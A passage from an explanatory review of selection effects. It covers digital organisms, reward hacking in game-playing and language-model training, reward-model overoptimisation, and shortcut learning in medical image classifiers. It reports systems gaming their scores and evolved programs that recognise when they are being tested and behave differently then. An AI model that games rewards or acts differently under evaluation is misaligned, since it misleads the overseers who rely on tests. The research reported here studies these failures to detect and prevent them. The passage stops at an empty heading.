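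They called this "survival of the flattest", after the landscape of narrow and broad peaks that Harris also uses. As an invented example, suppose a fast program makes 1.5 copies in the time a slow one makes 1. Suppose also that mutations ruin 60% of the fast program's copies but only 10% of the slow one's, and that all other copies work as well as the original.

- If 20% of copies mutate, the fast program leaves 1.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.6) = 1.32 working copies and the slow one leaves 1 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.98.
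- If 80% of copies mutate, the fast program leaves 0.78 and the slow one leaves 0.92.

When more than 62.5% of copies mutate, copying speed alone predicts the wrong winner, because fitness also depends on how many of the copies work. Wilke and Adami (2003) add that a population's average fitness can rise even while its members become slower at copying themselves. Harris cites a 2007 experiment on evolving viruses that confirmed the prediction, so the effect isn't limited to Avida.

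### Copying that starts from random code

Ray and Ofria both began with a program that could already copy itself. Biologists use the word "replicator" for anything that gets copied and whose features affect how often it is copied. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues asked whether replicators would appear if nobody wrote one.

The main experiment started with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a language with ten instructions. In each round, the system paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as one program, and cut it in half. A running program could overwrite its partner or itself. The system did not score or copy programs. Even so, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs.

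The replicators must have come mostly from programs rewriting themselves and one another, rather than from random mutation or from replicators present by chance at the start. In another 1,000 runs, replicators had taken over after 128 rounds in only 3. A working replicator planted by hand took over within 128 rounds 22% of the time. If replicators that occur by chance do about as well, only one or two runs in a hundred can have started with one. With no mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings, about half of the runs still produced a takeover.

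Self-replicators did not appear in every language. In one called SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, the shortest replicator Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long. None arose by itself in billions of executions, although one planted by hand would often take over. A variant of the language allowed a 25-byte replicator, with the same result. The researchers suspect that replicators rarely arise in languages where the shortest possible one is long, but they do not think length is the only factor.

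Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, also gave random programs a problem to solve. They used 524,288 programs of 32 bytes in the machine code of the Z80, a real 8-bit processor, divided into 32 groups, each with a polynomial to calculate. In every round, the system tested each program on three inputs. Passing raised a program's chance of being joined to a partner and run from 30% to as much as 100%, but the program still had to copy itself. If it solved the problem but could not copy itself, a neighbour's code would eventually overwrite it.

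Copying and problem solving both evolved, though at first they interfered with each other. The earliest replicators used a chain of instructions that moved two bytes at a time and filled all 32 bytes, leaving no room for anything else. As they spread, the number of solved problems fell. Later replicators used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. This took only a few bytes, and the number of solved problems rose again. Block copiers also survived mutations better, and they still took over, though more slowly, when the researchers removed the problems. When the researchers removed the block-copying instructions, a more complicated copying loop evolved, but it took over reliably only when there were problems to solve.

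Normally, 5% of pairings were with a program from anywhere in the population, so a solution to an easy polynomial could spread between groups and become the starting point for a harder one. Without this exchange, no group got beyond the simplest class of polynomials. Rewarding programs for coming close to the right answer made no significant difference.

Cicala and colleagues also found a milder version of Ofria's problem. The more steps a program took in the test, the lower they made its chance of meeting a partner. Programs began to stop as soon as they had the answer, and in a minority of runs they stopped early only in the test. During the test, one memory slot held the input, which was non-zero 15 times out of 16, but the same slot always held zero when the program met a partner. A program that stopped on a non-zero value could therefore save steps in the test and still run its copying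 code afterwards. This became more common as the penalty for long running times increased. Unlike Ofria's organisms, these programs still did what the test required, but they too relied on a difference that nobody had intended as a signal.

Programs did not get better at the problems by having to evolve their own copying. When the system made exact copies for them, populations solved more of the harder problems, because programs could use all 32 bytes for calculation.

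### Lewontin's conditions in tiny and large programs

Lewontin's three conditions are variation, differences in reproduction, and heredity. They separate these systems quite well.

| System | Variation | Differences in reproduction | Heredity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-tube RNA | Copying mistakes | Short strands finish sooner | Yes, each strand is the pattern for the next |
| Tierra | Flipped bits and faulty instructions | Speed, lifespan and use of neighbours' code | Yes, but it can fail in long programs |
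| Avida | Mutations | Copying speed and robustness | Yes, but weaker at high mutation rates |
| Random code before a takeover | Random bytes | Accidental copying of fragments | Hardly any |
| Random code after a takeover | Overwriting and, usually, mutations | Success at overwriting partners | Yes |
| SUBLEQ without a planted replicator | Random bytes | None observed | None observed |

Selection therefore acts on things that are not alive and that nobody scores. Heredity was the condition that random code lacked at first, and it never appeared in SUBLEQ. The conditions don't depend on size, so a large program that met all three would also be under selection, though meeting them would be harder for a large program, at least by random mutation.

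Ray thought ordinary machine code couldn't evolve much because almost any random change breaks it, so he designed Tierra's language to tolerate more changes. The Z80 results are some evidence against this view, because the Z80 is a real processor. But the programs that evolved in its code were only 16 or 32 bytes long. Harris points out that nearly all possible programs a terabyte long would crash or get stuck in a loop.

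Length also makes accurate copying less likely. If each instruction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being miscopied, an 80-instruction program copies itself perfectly 92% of the time, a 1,000-instruction program 37% of the time, and a 10,000-instruction program about once in 22,000 attempts. Two of Ray's communities died out soon after their main programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400 while the mutation rate stayed the same. He suspected that hardly any program could still copy itself accurately.

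Ordinary computers avoid this by copying files almost perfectly, but that leaves almost no variation between copies. Variation among large programs would therefore have to come mainly from people, training, or programs that redesign themselves, and such changes are not random like a flipped bit. The survival of the flattest depends on frequent copying errors, so it is a poor guide to software that computers copy exactly. Tierra's parasites also depended on any program being able to run its neighbours' code, which operating systems normally prevent.

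The test-recognition result probably carries over best, because it doesn't depend on short programs, random mutation or self-copying. It needs a test that decides which variants stay, a detectable difference between the test and normal running, and variants that inherit different responses to that difference. In Avida the difference was a fixed set of inputs, and in the Z80 experiment it was a single number. Large programs usually receive far more information about their surroundings, so a tester has many more differences to remove. Ofria could avoid the problem by watching his organisms in their normal environment and deleting any that misbehaved. He could safely let them misbehave first because all they could do was copy themselves inside a simulation.

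## Reward hacking, from video games to learned reward models, 2013 to 2022

Most machine learning systems change because their developers adjust them to raise a score, not because they copy themselves. A video game already has a score, but its designers chose the scoring for human players, who generally understand that the aim of a race is to win, even when the points reward something else.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, the rule that chooses what the system does next. For an Atari game, the policy is usually a network that takes in the pixels on the screen and gives each joystick movement a probability. A common method repeats three steps:

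1. The policy plays the game, picking movements at random according to its probabilities.
2. The algorithm adds up the points that followed each movement.
3. It adjusts the network so that movements followed by more points than usual become more probable, and the others less.

The algorithm knows nothing about the game except the points, so it strengthens whatever came before them.

### Boats, blocks and a blinking pyramid

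OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes reward hacking in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The aim is to finish the course quickly, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route. The researchers, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, had assumed that the score would reflect success in the race. Instead, their trained boat circled in a lagoon, timing its laps to knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It did not finish the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

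A simplified version shows how such a habit grows. Suppose a policy scores 10 points by racing or 12 by circling, and currently circles in 10% of games. The covariance between circling and score is 0.1 × 0.9 × (12 − 10) = 0.18. Suppose also that a single parameter θ sets the probability of circling at 1 / (1 + e^−θ). The simplest form of the method then raises θ, on average, by the covariance times the step size. With a step size of 1, θ rises from −2.20 to −2.02, and the policy circles in 11.7% of games. Covariance with the score drives the change, as in the Price equation, and after enough rounds the policy hardly ever races.

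Points along the way help a beginner that never finishes a race and would otherwise learn nothing from its attempts. DeepMind (2020) calls this reward shaping and warns that it can change which policy is best. A safe version rewards the boat for moving forward along the course and subtracts the same amount for moving back, so that a full circle earns nothing, whereas the targets in CoastRunners gave points again on every lap.

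Other ways of searching for a high score give similar results. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that played Nintendo games without reinforcement learning. The program searched a recording of Murphy playing for numbers in the console's 2,048 bytes of memory that tended to go up, and treated increases in those numbers as a sign of winning. It then tried sequences of button presses on a simulated console and kept the ones that made the numbers rise.

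The program played Super Mario Bros. quite well but was terrible at Tetris, in which falling blocks pile up unless the player packs them into complete lines. Placing a block earns a few points, so the program dropped blocks as fast as it could and never completed a line. Just before the next block would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed. Pausing helped in Bubble Bobble, where the program waited for about a thousand frames until one of the futures it was testing looked promising, then resumed and killed three monsters. In both games, it paused to avoid futures that its measure rated badly.

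Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to play Atari games with an evolutionary algorithm that tried 798 random variations of a network in each round and blended the best 50. In Q\*bert, a character hops between platforms while enemies chase it. One player stopped trying to complete the level and instead jumped off the edge whenever an enemy was right beside it. The enemy followed and died, which earned the player enough points for an extra life to replace the one it had lost, and it then repeated the process.

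Another player, also in the collection by Lehman and colleagues, finished the first level and then hopped about seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers could not work out, the game did not move on to the next level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million. The trick was unreliable, and the network scored low in 22 of 30 test games. Even so, it averaged about 263,000, while the networks from the other two training runs averaged about 17,000 and 5,000.

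Chrabaszcz and colleagues present finding the bug as a sign that their method explores well, which is fair if the aim is to score points. Exploiting the bug is a failure only if the points were meant to measure skill at Q\*bert.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A better scoring rule would have discouraged the circling in CoastRunners. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure that occurred even though the scoring rule was right. The researchers trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The agents received 10 points for collecting the coin and nothing for anything else, which was exactly what the researchers wanted to reward.

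During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end. Running right and going for the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so neither had a fitness advantage, as with the models that detect cows and grass. Running right was apparently easier to learn.

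Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when an agent remains capable in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. The definition concerns behaviour, so it leaves open whether the agent has anything like a goal inside it. Langosco and colleagues compare the effect with human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who tend to care more about food and love than about how many descendants they leave.

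An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it often. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

That agent had trained on 100,000 different levels, but this variety could not help because the coin was always at the right. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

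An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a useful step towards the reward. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, with two chests for every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents still tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

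### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of the problem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Circling and racing are such a pair in CoastRunners. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy score can never lower the true reward.

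Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic ranks cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2), so it is hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable. Omitting the kitchen leaves out at most 1 point, and any two different proxy scores differ by at least 1 point, so a higher proxy score never comes with a lower true value.

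The proxy is no longer safe if the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too. The proxy gives the first policy 1 point and the second 0.5, but their true values are 1 and 1.5.

The main theorem generalises this. Across all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The argument is easiest to follow for policies that can toss a coin at the start and then stick to the result:

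1. Take the best and the worst policy and mix them, following the best with some probability and otherwise the worst. As that probability rises from 0 to 1, both rewards rise smoothly from their minimum to their maximum.
2. Any other policy therefore matches one mixture in true reward and one mixture in proxy reward.
3. If these are different mixtures, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, which makes the pair hackable.
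4. So in an unhackable pair they are always the same mixture, and the two rewards rank all policies alike.

Only a perfect ranking passes this test, so it cannot separate good proxies from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues accept that it is arguably too strict. It counts policies that training would never find, and a proxy can be hackable without any hacking taking place. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a useful definition should first require the proxy to be reasonable, and then set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. The theorem does show that an imperfect proxy, however carefully designed, cannot be guaranteed safe under unlimited optimisation. If all the policies come from a finite list, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

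Experimenters tend to use a looser definition of reward hacking when classifying a system's behaviour. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) counts any behaviour that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Such behaviour was possible in every test example of Word Chain, one of the paper's tasks for language models, and in half the examples in two other tasks.

Whether training finds a hack may depend on how capable the system is. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for simulated traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents of different sizes on each. In five cases the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, in four of them suddenly.

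In one of the sudden cases, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The researchers wanted short journeys, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merged the car into traffic, which slowed the others slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the car before it merged. The many cars already on the motorway then didn't have to slow down, so average speed rose, even though the passengers in the stopped car were stuck. Selection can favour an exploit only if the network can learn a policy that uses it, and larger networks can learn more policies.

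Pan and colleagues report that most of their proxies were strongly correlated with the true reward, so checking the correlation would have given little warning of reward hacking. In four of the nine cases, more capable agents did no harm. Their count can't be used to estimate how often reward hacking happens, because they made the proxies faulty on purpose.

### Goodhart's law as a selection effect

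Goodhart's law is the saying "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The idea comes partly from a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996.

The law doesn't depend on cheating, though people often explain it with examples such as a school teaching to the test. Selecting candidates by an imperfect score has a similar effect even if none of them knows about the score.

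Suppose that a candidate's proxy score is its true value plus an independent error. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer chooses a candidate with a proxy score of 3. The value and the error add up to 3 and have the same distribution, so by symmetry each has an expected value of 1.5. The candidate is good, but only half as good as it looks. In general, for normal distributions with mean 0:

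**expected true value = proxy score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))**

If the error had three times the variance of the true value, the expected true value at a score of 3 would be 0.75. Selecting for high scores increases both the true value and the error, because the score covaries with both.

This is a fairly mild problem. A candidate with a score of 4 has an expected value of 2, so choosing higher scores still gives better candidates. The result is much worse when the error has heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. If an examiner occasionally types an extra zero, most marks will be right, but in a large enough school nearly all the highest marks will be typing mistakes.

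The difference comes from how quickly the tail of each distribution falls off. A proxy score of 10 could be a value of 5 plus an error of 5, or a value of 0 plus an error of 10. The density of the standard normal distribution is proportional to e^(−x²/2). If values and errors both follow it, the first combination has a density proportional to e^−25 and the second e^−50, so the first is about 70 billion times as likely. If the errors instead follow a heavy-tailed distribution, such as Student's t with two degrees of freedom, an error of 10 is only about seven times as rare as an error of 5. A value of 5 is still about 270,000 times as rare as a value of 0, so a score of 10 almost always comes from an ordinary candidate with a huge error.

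The table gives the expected true value for three kinds of error. The middle one, the Laplace distribution, has a density proportional to e^−|error| and tails of intermediate heaviness.

| Proxy score | Normal error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

More selection keeps helping when errors are normal and stops helping when they follow a Laplace distribution. When errors have heavy tails, more selection eventually reverses the earlier gains, until the chosen candidate is no better than one picked at random. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that the same three outcomes follow when the true value has an upper limit. They also show that normal errors can be dangerous if they are largest for bad candidates, because the highest scores then go to bad candidates with large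 errors. The Q\*bert bug resembles a heavy-tailed error because it gave nearly a million points in a game where the other networks averaged thousands.

### Best-of-n selection and learned reward models

OpenAI suggested that a small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. People are too slow to judge every attempt, so developers often train a reward model to predict their judgments. The reward model is usually a language model trained on pairs of answers in which a person marked the better one. It scores each new answer, and that score becomes the proxy for human judgment.

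The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n answers to the same question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This is a single round of selection with no copying, and a larger n means more selection pressure. The result depends heavily on how accurate the reward model is at the highest scores. When n is 64, there is a 47% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁴) that the selected answer scores in the top 1% of answers the language model would write to that question, so a reward model can be accurate on average and still select bad answers.

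Gao and colleagues measured the effect of increasing selection pressure. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of the pairs. Finally, they selected answers by proxy score and checked the gold scores of those answers.

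They measured optimisation by how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original model's, using a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For best-of-n, KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of KL, they found that these formulas fit the average gold score, with the original model's score set to 0:

**best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)**

**reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)**

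The values of α and β depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. Roughly, α is the early gain and β is the damage that builds up later.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = α/2β = 2, or n is about 147. At n = 1,000, KL is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 and d is 2.43, so the score has fallen to 2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43) = 0.95. At n = 60,000 it is 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it predicted the results up to 60,000.

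Gao and colleagues call the decline over-optimisation. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so they could be optimised further before the decline began. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Using a larger model to write the answers hardly changed where the peak came. This differs from Pan and colleagues' finding that larger agents hack more, but Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

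One of the questions Gao and colleagues used was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the winning answer was "A sponge". With n = 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. With n = 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, which had a higher gold score than "A sponge". So gold scores can be wrong too, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between those scores and what people want.

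Normally distributed errors cannot explain the decline, because with such errors a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers drifting away from those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

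### What later studies changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges quality. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than that it rises and then falls.

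Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the amount of data affects the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of KL, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. More optimisation therefore stops helping once KL reaches about log M. The gain also grows very slowly with more data, since doubling it requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

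Researchers still disagree about whether a decline is inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n leads to reward hacking when n is large. Gui and colleagues reply, in effect, that it depends on the tail of the errors. They used learned reward models to score real answers from several language models on five kinds of task with checkable solutions. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. But the tests had only 32 answers per question, so they could not reveal a decline that begins at a larger n.

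Developers can also repair the proxy during optimisation by collecting new human judgments and retraining the reward model. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting the optimisation into k such rounds adds βd ln k to the final score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation with diminishing returns. Another remedy is to combine several reward models, so that an answer has to score well on all of them. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), this reduces reward hacking without eliminating it, presumably because models with similar training share some of their errors.

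## Shortcuts in medical image classifiers, 2018 to 2026

A program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays has a simpler score than a chatbot or a program that races a boat. In training, its score depends on how closely its answers match doctors' diagnoses, so the score is correct if the diagnoses are. Problems usually come from the images. Like the CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, a collection of X-rays can contain a feature that correlates with the correct answer but isn't a sign of disease.

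An image classifier is a network that takes in the brightness of every pixel and gives each possible label a probability. Developers train it on images with known labels, often extracted by software from doctors' written reports. A common measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The error is 0.11 for a probability of 90% and 2.30 for a probability of 10%. Gradient descent adjusts the network to lower the average error. This procedure does not distinguish the lungs from the metal letter that technicians place beside a patient to show left or right, so any pattern correlated with the label can lower the error.

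### Two hospitals with different disease rates

Suppose that two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays and use different metal letters.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 800 | 200 |
| Hospital B | 100 | 900 |

A network that always answered "no pneumonia" would be right 55% of the time. One that recognised only the letters could answer "pneumonia" for hospital A and "no pneumonia" for hospital B, and be right for 1,700 of the 2,000 patients, or 85%. If it gave the probability of pneumonia as 80% for hospital A and 10% for hospital B, its average cross-entropy loss would be 0.41, compared with 0.69 if it gave every patient the best single probability, 45%.

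A white patch in the lung is a real sign of pneumonia. If it appeared in the images of 800 of the 900 sick patients and 200 of the 1,100 healthy ones, as the letter did, it would lower the error by the same amount. A network that had learned to use the patch could usually lower its error further by using the letter too.

Testing the network on new patients from the same two hospitals would not reveal the problem, because it could still use the letters to get about 85% right. At a third hospital, where 10% of patients have pneumonia and technicians use hospital A's letters, the network would diagnose everyone with pneumonia and be right 10% of the time. Even at hospital A it would be useless to a doctor, because it would give every patient the same answer.

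Medical studies often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the classifier scores a random sick patient higher than a random healthy one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. In this example, the letters alone give about 0.85.

### Five cases from 2018 to 2024

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. The labelling software there also counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.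 For the combined Mount Sinai and NIH patients, predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana. When the researchers tested it on each hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, so much of the 0.931 probably came from telling the hospitals apart. Another network did this almost perfectly, correctly identifying the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The metal letters helped, but covering them would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

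To check whether the difference in disease rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
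| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, scores rose at the original hospitals and fell in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the difference between the two columns in the last row is far too large to be due to chance.

Classifiers can also learn shortcuts from marks that doctors make on the skin. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, first without and then with purple surgical ink on the skin. Because of the ink, the network correctly cleared only 45.8% of the harmless moles, down from 84.1%, and false alarms rose from 17 to 58. The researchers suspect that ink was more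 common in the melanoma images used for training.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a dangerous shortcut in a network that detected pneumothorax, or air around the lung, which can make it collapse. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, and 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed one. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. The patients without drains most needed a diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

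This gap alone does not prove that the network used the drains, because treated cases may have been easier to see or more accurately labelled. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides stronger evidence. In two image collections, its classifier gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to images with drains, including those of patients without a pneumothorax.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect the disease using positive and negative X-rays from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) did the same in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive images came from a collection of 408 that others had gathered from scientific papers and websites, and their negative images came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The networks did well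 on new images from those sources but lost half their performance on X-rays from Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the negative image by about a million and divided those in the positive image by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Networks trained on Spanish images, where both classes came from the same region, still had the problem and also did badly on images from elsewhere. Simpler networks were no better. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically usable models, and names shortcuts as a major reason.

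Brandon Hill and colleagues at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which nobody would expect an X-ray to show. ZME Science reports results of 63% for beans and 73% for beer. These are probably AUCs, for which guessing would give 50%. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the networks could use differences between clinics and X-ray machines, and could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

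A knee X-ray may contain some real information about whether a patient drinks beer, because networks can often recognise a patient's sex from the image, and men and women differ in how much they drink. A prediction based on sex would be an indirect guess, not evidence that beer changes the knee.

### Why networks learn the easy feature

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped such failures together and distinguished them from overfitting. A shortcut still works on new images from the same source as the training images, whereas an overfitted network fails even on those because it has fitted accidents of its training images.

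Their simplest demonstration used pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A standard network classified new pictures of this kind easily, but it did no better than chance when the shapes changed places, because it had learned their positions instead of the shapes themselves. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, since the moons were smaller, so the training pictures did not show which rule the researchers wanted.

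Geirhos and colleagues compare the choice between such rules to the "principle of least effort" in linguistics, by which speakers tend to shorten words. How easily a network learns a rule depends on its design, its training data, its measure of error and its training method. The network in their demonstration could treat every position differently. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so it could not have learned that shortcut.

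A small calculation shows how gradient descent can favour one of two equally reliable features. Suppose a metal letter gives a signal of +3 for every sick patient and −3 for every healthy one, while a faint patch in the lung gives +1 and −1. The classifier multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results to get z, and calculates the probability of disease as 1 / (1 + e^−z). Both weights start at 0.

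The slope of the error for each weight is proportional to the size of its signal, so the letter's weight grows three times as fast as the patch's. The letter's signal is also three times as large, so the letter contributes nine times as much to z. When z reaches 5 for sick patients, 4.5 comes from the letter and 0.5 from the patch. The classifier now gives the right label a probability of 99.3%, and the slopes have shrunk to about 1% of their starting size, so little pressure remains to learn more about the patch. If a healthy patient's image has the letter that used to go with disease, z is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4, and the classifier gives a 98% probability of disease.

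Real networks are far more complicated, but experiments show the same tendency. Geirhos and colleagues cite studies in which networks relied on a single informative pixel and ignored the rest of the image. They also cite evidence that gradient descent favours simple functions, and note that with the usual measure of error, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Image networks also tend to rely on texture and overlook shape, so they may classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) reviews similar findings and notes that collecting more images helps little if they share the same bias.

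### How researchers detect shortcuts

The most direct check for shortcuts is to test a classifier at a hospital that supplied none of its training images. This exposed the problems in the pneumonia and COVID-19 networks, but an outside hospital may share the shortcut. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a drain, so a network that detects drains could score well at any hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks used patients' positioning, which differed between positive and negative images in both the original and the Spanish collections. Half of the networks' performance disappeared on the Spanish images, and shortcuts could explain some of the rest, so they concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the performance.

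Altering an image gives more specific evidence, because everything except the suspected feature stays the same. Examples include adding ink to a mole and swapping the markers on two X-rays. Researchers often decide what to alter by making a heat map, which shows the pixels that most affect the classifier's answer. However, a highlighted patch of lung does not show which property of the patch mattered, and Zech and colleagues call such methods inexact.

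DeGrave and colleagues also trained a network to make negative X-rays look positive. It changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but also added or removed markers and altered the edges of the images. *RoentMod* describes a newer program that edits chest X-rays so developers can find and correct shortcuts.

Another approach is to look for groups of patients on whom a classifier does badly. In Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' study, a radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no chest drain. The researchers then tried to find this group automatically by grouping pneumothorax images by the network's internal measurements. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in one low-error group and 17% of those in a high-error group. The same method did not usefully separate the groups they had identified in a collection of bone X-rays.

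Poor results in a group do not always point to a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a hip-fracture network detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones, which may be harder to see. Comparing results across the usual groups can also miss the cause of poor performance. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that checks based on patients' records cannot find differences in image quality that nobody recorded.

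Developers can also look for shortcuts before they train a classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of difference between positive and negative images. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast in a popular COVID-19 collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. When the networks detect no differences, this rules out only the kinds of shortcut they can detect.

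### What happens when developers remove them

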